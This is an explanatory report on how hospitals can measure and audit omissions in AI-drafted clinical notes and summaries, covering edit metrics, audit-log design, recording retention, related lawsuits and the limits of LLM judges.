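At UC Davis, the scribe's supplier counted every word the physician added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. At NYU Langone, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the final version, and divided that by the length of the longer text. At a teaching hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient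 messages*, reported "words adjusted", which is the difference in word count between the draft and the sent reply, divided by the word count of the draft.

The table applies the three formulas to two ways of editing a 300-word draft.

| Formula | Cut the draft to 100 words | Replace all 300 words with 300 others |
|---|---|---|
| UC Davis supplier | 200% | 100% |
| NYU Langone | About 67% | High, but under 100% because some letters match by chance |
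| Groningen, "words adjusted" | 67% | 0% |

A hospital that compares its edit rate with a published one must first check that both use the same formula. Even when they do, the rate depends heavily on who is editing. Taylor and colleagues report that UC Davis physicians left 14.9% of drafts untouched and changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

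These differences don't seem to reflect the quality of the drafts. Ear, nose and throat doctors edited the most, changing a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors. Yet all 26 of the ear, nose and throat drafts that physicians rated for quality got a perfect score, while some family medicine drafts scored as low as 1.8 out of 4. The samples are small, and the rated drafts weren't necessarily the ones with editing data.

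The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. If Anna Reed's doctor adds "aspirin caused throat swelling" to a 300-word note, the edit changes just over 1% of the words, while rewriting the opening paragraph to suit the doctor's taste could change 20%.

In the NYU Langone study, the text that residents edited less was more complete but less accurate. Ten residents spent ten minutes reading a patient's chart and then had three minutes to improve an account of the hospital stay, without knowing whether a physician or an AI tool had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and rated the AI accounts as more complete. But in 52 of 200 comparisons they found fewer invented or wrong statements in the physician's account, and in only 19 did they find fewer in the AI's. Most of these errors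 were minor, and the models dated from 2023.

### What clinicians change

Reading clinicians' edits reveals more than measuring their size. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final text in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Software marked every changed word, and eight coders sorted the 713 edited passages by topic.

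Most of the edits concerned clinical facts rather than style. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%, while only about 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Sorting edits by topic could show a hospital where its tool tends to fail.

About 31% of the individual word-level changes were insertions, but this isn't an omission rate. When a clinician changes "cramping" to "cramping at night", the scribe may have left out something the patient said, or the clinician may have known it from an earlier visit. The coders couldn't tell which because they compared the drafts with the final notes, not with recordings. The sample also contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it provides no information about errors in unedited notes.

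### Text overlap and discarded drafts

Researchers often compare a draft with the final text using scores developed for machine translation and automatic summarization. The simplest versions, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, count the words the two texts share. In the Groningen study, ROUGE-1 is in effect the share of the draft's words that remain in the sent message, and BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the sent message's words that came from the draft.

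If a draft reads "It is safe to take ibuprofen with your tablets" and the doctor inserts "not" before "safe", all nine words of the draft survive, so ROUGE-1 is 100%. Nine of the ten words in the final sentence come from the draft, so BLEU-1 is 90%. Both scores suggest that the draft needed almost no correction. When a doctor rewords a draft without changing its meaning, both scores fall, wrongly suggesting that the draft needed correction.

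Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in 2024 as they answered 919 patient messages. Epic's software offered a draft written by GPT-4, and the clinician could start from it or from a blank page. Clinicians started from the draft for 529 replies (58%). But in 302 of these, the BLEU-1 score, a measure of word overlap between the draft and the reply, was below 10%, which the researchers took as a sign that the clinician had discarded most of the draft. By that measure, clinicians made real use of the draft in only 227 replies (25%).

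That figure may be too low. ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 are both based on the words two texts share, so the scores should be fairly close when the texts are of similar length. In the group with little overlap, the median draft had 50 words and the median reply 37, yet the median ROUGE-1 was 58% and the median BLEU-1 was 1%. Counting shared words can't easily produce such a gap, so the software may have calculated one of the scores differently from how the study describes. If the 58% is right, many of these clinicians kept more of the draft than the researchers concluded.

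Discarded drafts are a clearer signal, since a clinician either uses a draft or doesn't. In Groningen, the share of replies that started from the draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics. But clinicians may reject a draft for many reasons besides errors. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, so for many questions the draft may have been accurate but useless.

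In one example from the study, a patient who had recently had norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft advised waiting three weeks, because the virus can remain in the stool that long. The clinician advised waiting four weeks and added that more tests might follow if the result was high. The clinician may have corrected an error and filled an omission, or may have preferred a safer margin, and overlap scores can't be used to determine which. The study concluded that the pattern of use implied the tool was safe, but it didn't check the sent replies for errors.

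*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians often either edit drafts heavily or use only the sections they trust. A doctor who never uses the scribe's assessment and plan will make no corrections to that section, however bad it is.

### Ratings and comments

Many tools let users vote thumbs up or down, give a star rating or write a comment. The usual summary is the share of positive votes or the average number of stars. A star average can hide a rare, dangerous error. If 49 users give a tool five stars and one gives it one star because it left out an allergy, the average is still 4.92.

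A bigger problem is that few users rate the outputs. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an academic medical centre's tool for summarising patient records and answering clinicians' questions about them. Users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Nurses rated more often than most, and residents, who used the tool heavily, seldom did. In the final 19 weeks, users rejected 39% of the outputs they rated, but they may be more likely to rate an output when they are annoyed, so this figure can't be taken as the share of all outputs that were bad.

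The researchers trained a statistical model to predict which outputs users would reject. It used the wording of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. Given one rejected and one accepted output, it ranked the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a hospital set it to flag only the riskiest questions, 22 of its 25 flags would be right, but it would miss 146 of the 168 rejections. If set to catch nearly every rejection, it would flag 415 of the 427 questions.

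The predictor might help a hospital decide which users need support, but it can't detect errors such as omissions, because it runs before the tool has produced an answer. It was only slightly less accurate when it wasn't given the question. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten outputs they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The nurse practitioners may have asked easier questions, needed less detail, or noticed fewer gaps.

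Comments are the most useful kind of feedback on omissions because clinicians can use them to name what is missing. One cardiology physician rejected a summary because it left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock, a failure of the heart to pump enough blood. A hospital could check such a complaint against the chart the same day. But the physician could report the omissions only because they already knew these facts or had looked them up, and a clinician who relied on the summary alone would not have known that anything was missing.

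### Time before signing

The record system's log shows when a user opened a draft and when they signed or sent it. Researchers in Groningen measured the time from a clinician's last look at the patient's message to the start of the reply, and from there to sending it. When clinicians used a substantial part of the draft, they took a median of 53 seconds to start, compared with 34 seconds for a blank reply. They then wrote faster, so the total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds compared with 157 for a blank reply.

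A very short review time can show that a doctor didn't read the whole draft. The AI summaries at NYU Langone averaged 282 words, which takes over a minute to read at a normal speed, so a doctor who signs one after ten seconds can't have read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the doctor may have been on the phone with the draft open. The Groningen researchers excluded waits of more than ten minutes before a reply and drafting times of more than six minutes for this reason, though this may also have removed some of the most careful reviews.

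A doctor may read every word of a draft without comparing it with its source. If a clinic's doctors read all their drafts carefully but never thought back to the conversation, their review times would look excellent, but most omissions would go uncorrected.

### Two clinics with the same edit rate

Suppose two clinics each sign 1,000 AI-drafted notes a month, and doctors at each edit 100 of them. In both clinics, 40 of these edits restore an important missing fact and 60 only change the wording. A dashboard of edit rates would show 10% for both.

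| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an important omission | 80 | 400 |
| Share of omissions that doctors catch | 50% | 10% |
| Omissions corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Notes signed with an omission | 40 | 360 |

Clinic A has good drafts, and its doctors catch errors about as well as the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues. In clinic B, most doctors sign without reading, and a few careful ones make nearly all the corrections. Clinic B's records contain nine times as many omissions as clinic A's.

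If *r* is the share of drafts with an omission and *c* is the share of those that doctors catch, the share of notes with a correction is *r* × *c*, and the share signed with an omission is *r* × (1 − *c*). Only the share with a correction is observed, and many combinations of *r* and *c* would make it 4%.

The same thing can happen within one clinic over time. Suppose that after a year clinic A's tool has got worse and omits something important from 160 drafts a month. Its doctors have come to trust the tool and catch only 25% of the omissions. They still correct 40 notes a month, so the line on the dashboard stays flat, but the number of notes signed with an omission has tripled from 40 to 120.

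Clinic B's logs could also raise suspicion, for example if most doctors sign within seconds and three people make nearly all the edits. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, because a change in either may mean that physicians are reviewing differently. But someone has to compare signed notes with their sources to find out how many omissions remain. If auditors checked 50 random notes from each clinic and found every omission, they would expect about two faulty notes at clinic A and 18 at clinic B.

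### What edits can say about omissions

An edit can confirm an omission if someone checks it against the source. If Reed's doctor adds the aspirin reaction and the recording contains it, the scribe left it out. Adding the swollen knee would not reveal an omission, because nobody mentioned the knee aloud. Counting all additions would mix the two, but a hospital that checks them can collect real omissions and learn which kinds of fact its tool tends to leave out.

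The number of confirmed omissions is only a minimum. It is half of the true number at clinic A and a tenth at clinic B. Estimating the true number requires knowing what share of omissions doctors miss, and the experiments so far are too small and too different from everyday work to establish that. For chart summaries, even a minimum may be unavailable, since clinicians often read them without editing or signing anything.

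A rise in corrections is easier to interpret than a fall. If corrections of missing facts double across many doctors in the week after a software update, the drafts have probably got worse, because doctors are unlikely to all become more careful at once. If corrections fall, the tool may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking the drafts. To tell which, a hospital has to compare a random sample of drafts with their sources, including drafts that nobody edited.

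## What would an auditable log have to record?

To audit a drafting tool, a hospital needs a record of what the model received, what it wrote and what the clinician did with the result, as well as who opened or changed the patient's record and when. The audit logs that US hospitals already keep show who and when, which is what a hospital needs to know after a privacy breach. They don't have to contain the draft or its source, and an auditor needs copies of both to compare them.

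### What record systems already log

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires audit logs. Its one-sentence audit-control rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b) (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*), requires hospitals, clinics and the companies that handle patient data for them to have some means to "record and examine activity in information systems" that contain electronic health information. The rule doesn't specify what an entry must contain or how often anyone must review it.

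The federal rules for certifying health record software are more detailed. *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), from ONC, the office that sets the rules, gives the text of the main criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(d)(2). The software must log actions on health information by default, with times from a synchronised clock. If users can switch the log off, only a limited set of them may be allowed to do so. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must be able to detect tampering. One way to detect tampering is to store a hash, a short code calculated from the log's text that changes if anyone alters the text. Since 2017, developers have met this criterion by declaring that their software complies, and the certifying body checks only that they have made the declaration.

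A companion criterion, 170.315(d)(3), covers the reports users can generate from the log. Under ONC's *Audit reports* (2024), a user must be able to produce a report for a chosen period and sort it by each type of logged data. HTI-5, the deregulatory rule of October 2026, kept both criteria, according to the National Law Review.

The criteria refer to a technical standard, ASTM E2147-18, for the content of each entry. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs*, an entry identifies the user, the patient, the time, the type of action and the device or location. These fields leave out a lot of clinical detail. ONC explains in its guidance that a log may record that a user opened a patient's medication list without recording which medicines were on it.

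For Anna Reed's visit, such a log might show that her doctor opened the chart at 9:58, added a note at 12:46 and signed it a minute later, and that an emergency doctor opened the note in November. A privacy officer could use it to check whether a curious neighbour had read her chart. But it wouldn't show that Reed had mentioned aspirin, or that software had written the note.

A requirement that comes closer to what an auditor needs is that both the old and new versions be identifiable when a user changes or deletes information, so that an investigator can reconstruct the chart's changes in order. This requirement would preserve the AI draft if the record system treated the draft as part of the chart from the start. If the scribe keeps the draft in its own app until the doctor finishes editing, the record system's log begins with the edited text. ONC also treats copying and pasting in Microsoft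 Windows as outside certification, so a note pasted from a separate scribe could look as if the doctor had typed it.

### The fields an AI drafting log would add

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) observe that existing audit logs don't capture the use of AI models. They propose MedLog, a format with a record for every run of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The system opens the record when the run starts and adds to it later, so a run that crashes still leaves an entry.

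The researchers tried MedLog at four sites and collected about 3.1 million records. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the records revealed a fault in a model that predicts organ failure. For patients who were about to deteriorate, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test got older, so a doctor could have mistaken stale data for recovery. Earlier testing had suggested that the effect was minor. The researchers found the fault because they had logged the model's inputs alongside its outputs. None of the four systems drafted notes, so MedLog is untested on scribes.

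HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, is working on a format called *AI Provenance* that could carry some of the same information between systems. The format, which HL7 classes as a trial standard, defines a record of the model used, the data the model received and the output it generated.

The next table adapts these ideas to drafting tools.

| Field | What to store | Question an auditor could not answer without it |
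|---|---|---|
| Source | The recording and transcript or the patient's message, or a pointer to them | Did the patient mention the missing fact? |
| Retrieved notes | A list of the earlier notes the model received | Did the model ever see the note that contained the fact? |
| Model version | The exact model and its settings | Did the omissions begin when the supplier changed the model? |
| Prompt version | The full instructions, including templates and personal preferences | Did someone tell the model to leave out this kind of fact? |
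| Untouched draft | The text exactly as the model wrote it | Did the model omit the fact, or did the clinician delete it? |
| Edits | Each addition and deletion, with its time and author | Who changed the passage, and when? |
| Time on screen | How long the draft was open and in view | Did the clinician have time to read it all? |
| Signer | The person who signed or sent the text | Was the person who checked the draft at the visit? |
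| Final text | The signed note or sent message | Did the omission reach the record or the patient? |
| Later reuse | Links to later drafts and summaries that used the note | Which other documents may have the same gap? |

The log would have to record the model version because an update can change quality abruptly. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, compared seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, where several of them work. Another AI model scored the notes against criteria that clinicians wrote. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through four versions, despite changes to the prompts and the software, then rose to about 95% when the developers switched to newer language models. An update could also make the notes worse, and a hospital that hadn't logged the version might wrongly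 blame its doctors or its patients' accents.

An auditor needs the prompt to judge whether a missing fact is a fault. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of how AI-written notes affect the models that later read them, had a model summarise hospital notes under one of two instructions. One was to write a private working note with only what the clinician needed to remember, and the other was to write a formal handover that someone new to the case could work from. An omission that might be reasonable in the private note could be dangerous in the handover.

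Many existing logs don't record time on screen. The ASTM standard has a section on the duration of access, but the certification criteria don't include it. *Auditable events and tamper-resistance (MU3)*, a page by the developers of the open-source record system OpenEMR, explains that they dropped duration logging for this reason. The times of opening and signing still give an upper limit on time on screen.

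Later reuse is the hardest field to fill, because at the time a doctor signs a note, nobody knows which tools will retrieve it. The simplest solution is for every tool to log the notes it retrieves. An auditor who finds a faulty note can then search those logs to see which tools retrieved it.

### Tracing a lost allergy

Suppose Reed's clinic had kept such a log, and its scribe had first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then written the note from that list. The entry for her visit might look like this.

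| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Visit | 9 March 2026, 10:02 to 10:18 |
| Recording | On the supplier's server; deletion due 8 April |
| Transcript | At 6 min 12 s, Reed says aspirin once made her throat swell; speaker label "patient" |
| Retrieved notes | Medication list (pantoprazole); allergy list (empty) |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since January |
| Prompt version | "Short note" 7, in use since 2 March; limits the history to today's complaint |
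| Extracted facts | 17 facts, including "aspirin: throat swelling" |
| Untouched draft | 142 words; aspirin not mentioned |
| Edits | At 12:46, the doctor deletes "previous stomach ulcer" |
| Time on screen | 38 seconds |
| Signer | Reed's family doctor, at 12:47 |
| Final text | 139 words; aspirin not mentioned |
| Later reuse | 9 November, chart summary in the emergency department |

When the emergency doctor's prescription makes Reed's throat swell, an auditor can work backwards from the chart summary, which doesn't mention the allergy. The note it was based on doesn't mention it either, so the summary tool didn't drop it. The signed note matches the original draft except that the ulcer was deleted, so the doctor who signed it didn't remove the allergy. The transcript has Reed's words with the right speaker label, which rules out a speech recognition error. The allergy is also in the list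 of extracted facts, so it must have disappeared when the model turned that list into a note.

The doctor also missed the gap. More than two hours after the visit, the draft was on screen for 38 seconds, about long enough to read 142 words once.

The log shows where the allergy was lost but doesn't prove why. The new prompt is the most obvious possible cause, since the clinic had introduced it a week earlier and it included an instruction to keep to the day's complaint. To test this, the auditor could run the same list of facts through the old and new prompts 20 times each. One run of each wouldn't be enough because the output can vary, as it did with the Mount Sinai summaries. If the allergy was missing 15 times with the new prompt and once with the old one, the clinic would have good reason to check every note written since 2 March.

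Shah and colleagues describe one such investigation. A clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The scribe works in four stages and can log each stage's prompts, responses, timing and model settings. The developers traced the error to vague instructions about speakers in the second stage's prompt, so they rewrote it and also changed the speech recognition supplier. Complaints about mixed-up speakers then fell to two, but it is hard to know how much each change helped. Detailed logs don't solve every case. The developers also list a problem in which one patient's data contaminated another's, and its cause is still unclear.

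### Should hospitals keep the recordings?

The auditor in Reed's case starts work in November, seven months after the supplier deleted the recording. If the clinic had also deleted the transcript and the extracted facts, the auditor would have a draft and a signed note that agree, but could not tell from the log whether Reed had mentioned aspirin.

Most recordings are kept only briefly. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* Hospitals seldom publish their policies. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most and perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the notes are final. That claim is based on conversations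 among colleagues and in professional networks.

Short retention periods can undermine even routine audits. If a hospital deletes recordings after 14 days and draws its audit sample at the end of each month, it will already have deleted more than half of that month's recordings.

The first reason to delete recordings is privacy. A recording contains everything people said, including remarks about relatives and things the patient later regrets mentioning. In research on consent for ambient scribes reported by HTN (2026), 98.1% of patients considered it very important to know who could access the recordings. According to HTN's headline, patients are likely to censor themselves on mental and sexual health. If keeping recordings longer makes patients more guarded, the notes could have gaps that no one could detect from a log.

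According to IPCSG, hospitals delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice claims, and they usually do so after clinicians have had time to edit the note but before a lawyer would typically file suit. But Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that a transcript showing sound reasoning could be valuable evidence in a doctor's defence. They also point out that immediate deletion makes it impossible to check the transcript's accuracy later.

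### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

A lawsuit in San Diego shows how both sides of this dispute can arise from one visit. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in July 2025. Sharp had started using a scribe from the company Abridge that April. According to Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, Saucedo claims the clinic recorded the visit without his consent and that he found out only from reading his notes. California law generally requires both the patient and the clinician to agree before a recording starts.

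Saucedo filed a proposed class action in late November 2025, seeking damages and a correction to his records. The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). The suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reports. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation.

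If the scribe added a statement of consent that nobody gave, an auditor could check for that hallucination by listening to the recording. But Saucedo objects to the recording itself. *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a guide from the AI compliance company Glacis, says the clinic allegedly told him that the audio would stay on the supplier's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic couldn't remove it sooner. Counted from a July visit, those 30 days ended by 30 August, almost three months before he sued. If the supplier followed that schedule, it deleted the recording before a court could hear it.

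Other patients have made similar claims. In their survey of privacy suits, Holland & Knight (2026) list a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with the same allegation of false consent statements as Saucedo's. TechTarget reported that patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026 over their use of Abridge's scribe. These are allegations, but they suggest that a consent field would be a useful addition to the log. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, advises physicians to obtain and document verbal consent at every visit before they start the scribe. If a staff member records that consent in the log, the hospital doesn't have to rely on a sentence that the model may have made up.

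### Ways to compromise

Misrai and colleagues propose that hospitals keep the audio for a short period with restricted access, either until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a fixed time that allows quality checks. The hospital would then delete the audio and keep a transcript under a code instead of the patient's name. A fixed period is better for finding omissions, because a doctor who has overlooked a missing allergy will validate the text anyway, which would end access to the audio an auditor needs to find the mistake. But even 90 days would have been too short for Reed, whose allergic reaction came after eight months.

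Another option is to keep a random sample of recordings for longer. A hospital that records 10,000 visits a month could keep 2% of them, which would give auditors 200 complete visits. The hospital would have to choose the visits before anyone read the drafts, or the sample might favour interesting failures. It should also ask patients for permission, though this could bias the sample because those who refuse may have had more sensitive conversations than those who agree. A sample helps to estimate how often the tool omits things, but it rarely helps to investigate a particular injury, since a recording such as Reed's would have only a one in 50 chance of being kept.

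A hospital could instead keep the list of facts that software extracts from each transcript and delete everything else. Reed's list would have been enough to prove that the model had the information about the aspirin. It would also be less intrusive than a recording of her voice, though it would still be private health information. But if the transcript omits the allergy, the list will too, and the extraction software can also omit or invent facts. An auditor should therefore check some lists against the recordings before the hospital deletes the recordings.

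Hashes have the narrower use of verifying a transcript. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI use in scientific writing, recommends storing hashes of prompts and responses instead of the text. If someone later produces a transcript, a matching hash shows that it is the original. But nobody can recover the words from a hash, so it can't reveal an omission once the transcript is gone. A pointer to a deleted recording can't reveal one either. The audit log may well outlast the evidence it refers to, since the ASTM standard sets a ten-year minimum for keeping audit logs, according to iTeh Standards.

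The last compromise is to keep more information but let fewer people see it. Noori and colleagues suggest that the AI log hold references to clinical data where possible, and that hospitals keep it separate from the legal medical record and limit access by role. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at the firm Epstein Becker Green, similarly recommends separating clinician-reviewed content, drafts, and technical logs. Misrai and colleagues would also keep audit findings away from managers who decide on discipline, since doctors who fear punishment may start tailoring what they say to the recording instead of to the patient.

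Separate storage doesn't guarantee that the material will stay out of court. ProAssurance warns that most malpractice suits already include a request for all relevant digital communications and metadata in the medical record. Misrai and colleagues note that the rules on transcripts vary by jurisdiction. The hospital also may not control the files, because the supplier holds the audio, transcript, draft and metadata (Physicians Practice, 2026). A hospital that wants them for an audit should secure access in its contract.

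A workable arrangement might be to keep the drafts, edits, prompts, version numbers and fact lists for as long as the notes, all recordings for about a month, and a random sample of recordings until auditors have finished with them. Nobody has shown that this mix is the best. This arrangement would have let the auditor trace Reed's allergy, and would let a hospital measure omissions without permanently archiving private conversations.

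### Errors that happen before the scribe hears them

Even a complete log can be misleading if an interpreter makes errors during the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial scribes on recordings of five scripted medical visits in Spanish and English. The scripts included 20 deliberate interpreter errors, and three medical students played the patient, the clinician and the interpreter. One scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes, and the other carried 12 (60%).

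The interpreter's omissions were especially likely to reach the note. Of the nine omissions, one scribe carried over six and the other seven. In one scenario, a parent said in Spanish that a child wheezed, and the interpreter left this out. One scribe recovered the wheezing from the Spanish, but the other's note mentioned only a night-time cough. An auditor who read only the English half of the transcript would find nothing missing from that note, but a Spanish speaker with the full recording could find the omission.

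The researchers had only the finished notes, not the transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the speech recognition had failed to transcribe the Spanish or the language model had ignored it in favour of the English. The source field of a log would show which had happened. Twenty scripted errors are also too few to estimate how often errors are carried over in real clinics, and the result depends partly on how the researchers counted. In one visit the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools too. If the researchers had not counted cases like this as carried over, the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

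Errors in what the interpreter told the patient are even harder to find from the note. In one scenario, the clinician said to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so the researchers counted the error as not carried over, and an auditor who compared the notes with the clinician's words would pass them. But the patient had been told to take it too often, and the next doctor to read the chart would have no reason to suspect this.

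## Can a second AI model find what a draft left out?

A second AI model can find some omissions, but in the most detailed test so far, the best methods flagged only a quarter to just over a third of the notes with omissions. These methods list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. Models that simply read the note and judged whether anything was missing did little better than chance.

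### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a second language model used to find faults in a draft. It receives the source, the draft and instructions, and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults. For example, a hospital could give it the transcript of Anna Reed's visit and the draft note, ask for a score from 0 to 10, and send every draft that scores below 8 to a person.

The judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that flags every draft has perfect sensitivity.

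Hospitals want LLMs to judge drafts because people can't check every one. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), physicians took about ten minutes to compare an AI summary with the three to five notes it was made from. If each of the 16 million monthly uses of Epic's summaries produced a new summary, checking them all at that pace would take about 2.7 million hours a month, the full-time work of more than 16,000 doctors. Some hospitals have started testing automated checks. Penn Medicine in Philadelphia is testing a second AI audit for Chart Hero, its tool for answering clinicians' questions about a chart, according to *Penn Medicine develops AI tool to streamline EHR data retrieval* in Becker's Hospital Review.

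Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but that their reliability varied a lot between tasks. They also list known biases that can lead a judge to favour longer texts, overrate fluent writing with weak reasoning, or prefer the output of related models. The bias towards fluency is a particular worry for omissions, because a note that leaves out an allergy can still be fluent.

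### A nine-item scale for summaries

The best-known tool for rating AI summaries is PDSQI-9, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed it with staff from Epic and other institutions. On eight of its items, raters use a five-point scale to score how accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct a summary is, and how well it cites its sources and draws the facts together. The ninth item covers whether the summary contains stigmatising language.

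Omissions are rated under the scale's "thorough" item. An omission is pertinent if the missing information would prompt someone to act. For example, if a specialist recommends that the family doctor order a bone density scan, omitting that recommendation is pertinent. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only "potentially pertinent". A summary scores 3 out of 5 if it has one pertinent omission and 1 if it has several.

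Suppose a summary of Reed's chart leaves out her reaction to aspirin but is otherwise perfect. It scores 3 for thoroughness and 5 on the other seven five-point items, an average of 4.75. A hospital that tracks only the average would consider the summary excellent, so it should track the thoroughness score separately.

Seven physicians tested the scale with 779 ratings of summaries from a set of 200. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure describes the reliability of the physicians' average score, which is steadier than any one physician's. Krippendorff's alpha, which is based on disagreements between individual raters, was 0.575 overall and 0.421 for thoroughness. The physicians disagreed more about thoroughness when the original notes were longer.

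The choice of summaries probably made agreement easier. To get a wide range of quality, the researchers had two weaker models write half of the summaries and instructed them to make mistakes. Physicians can more easily tell such a summary from a good one than notice one gap in an otherwise good summary.

### The automated version

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had language models instead of physicians apply the scale. The best-performing model was OpenAI's o3-mini, with five worked examples in its prompt. On 40 summaries set aside for testing, its scores had an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. Each evaluation took an average of 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

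The 0.818 combines the scale's items, so it doesn't show how well the judge finds omissions. The judge was also lenient, typically giving the same score as the physicians or one point higher. On thoroughness, an extra point turns a 3 (one pertinent omission) into a 4 (no pertinent omissions).

Having several models discuss the scores didn't raise agreement with physicians. In one example, the physicians' median score for organisation was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave 3. When copies of the model discussed the same summary, two of them gave it a 5, and the copy in charge accepted that score because the two agreed with each other.

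UW Health, the university's health system, announced on 25 November 2026 that the scale, its scoring rules and the software for the judge are available for free in Epic's open-source repository. According to WisBusiness' *UW Health* (2026), any health system can use them, whether or not it uses Epic's record software. Much of this isn't new, since Croxford and colleagues had linked to the prompt in that repository in 2025.

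UW Health uses the scale to monitor both chart summaries and AI-drafted clinic notes, but Croxford and colleagues tested the judge only on summaries and wrote that other kinds of text would need further validation. Epic staff co-wrote both validation papers, and Epic sells summary tools that the scale can grade. In teaching slides on the scale, Liao and Chen (2026) of the University of Wisconsin list "metric gaming" as a common pitfall. A developer could, for instance, tune a tool to score well on the scale without making it more useful to clinicians.

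### A test with 500 planted errors

To test whether a judge can notice one missing fact, researchers need notes in which they know exactly what is missing. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes. The notes in each pair are identical except for one planted error. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202.

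The consultations were invented or acted. For each one, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note. Other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to correct the note before planting an error.

Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the corrected notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes notes that still contain part of the fact or a second mention of it.

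The researchers tested eight judge designs, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with each tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The design that did best on omissions reached about 0.63. It scored the flawed note lower in 43% of omission pairs, gave both notes the same score in 41%, and scored the flawed note higher in the remaining 16%.

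The table shows four of the eight designs, including the best and worst for each type of error.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |

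Across all eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The physicians in Biro's simulation didn't show this gap, though four planted errors are too few to rule it out.

### Why the paired score is flattering

Paired discrimination makes a judge look better than it would be in use, because a hospital never has a complete version of the note to compare with the draft. Suppose a judge scores the complete version of Reed's note 8.6 and the version without her allergy 8.4. It has ordered the pair correctly, but a hospital that flags notes below 8 would flag neither. Raising the threshold to 8.5 would catch the missing allergy, but would also flag every complete note that scored below 8.5 for another reason, such as clumsy wording.

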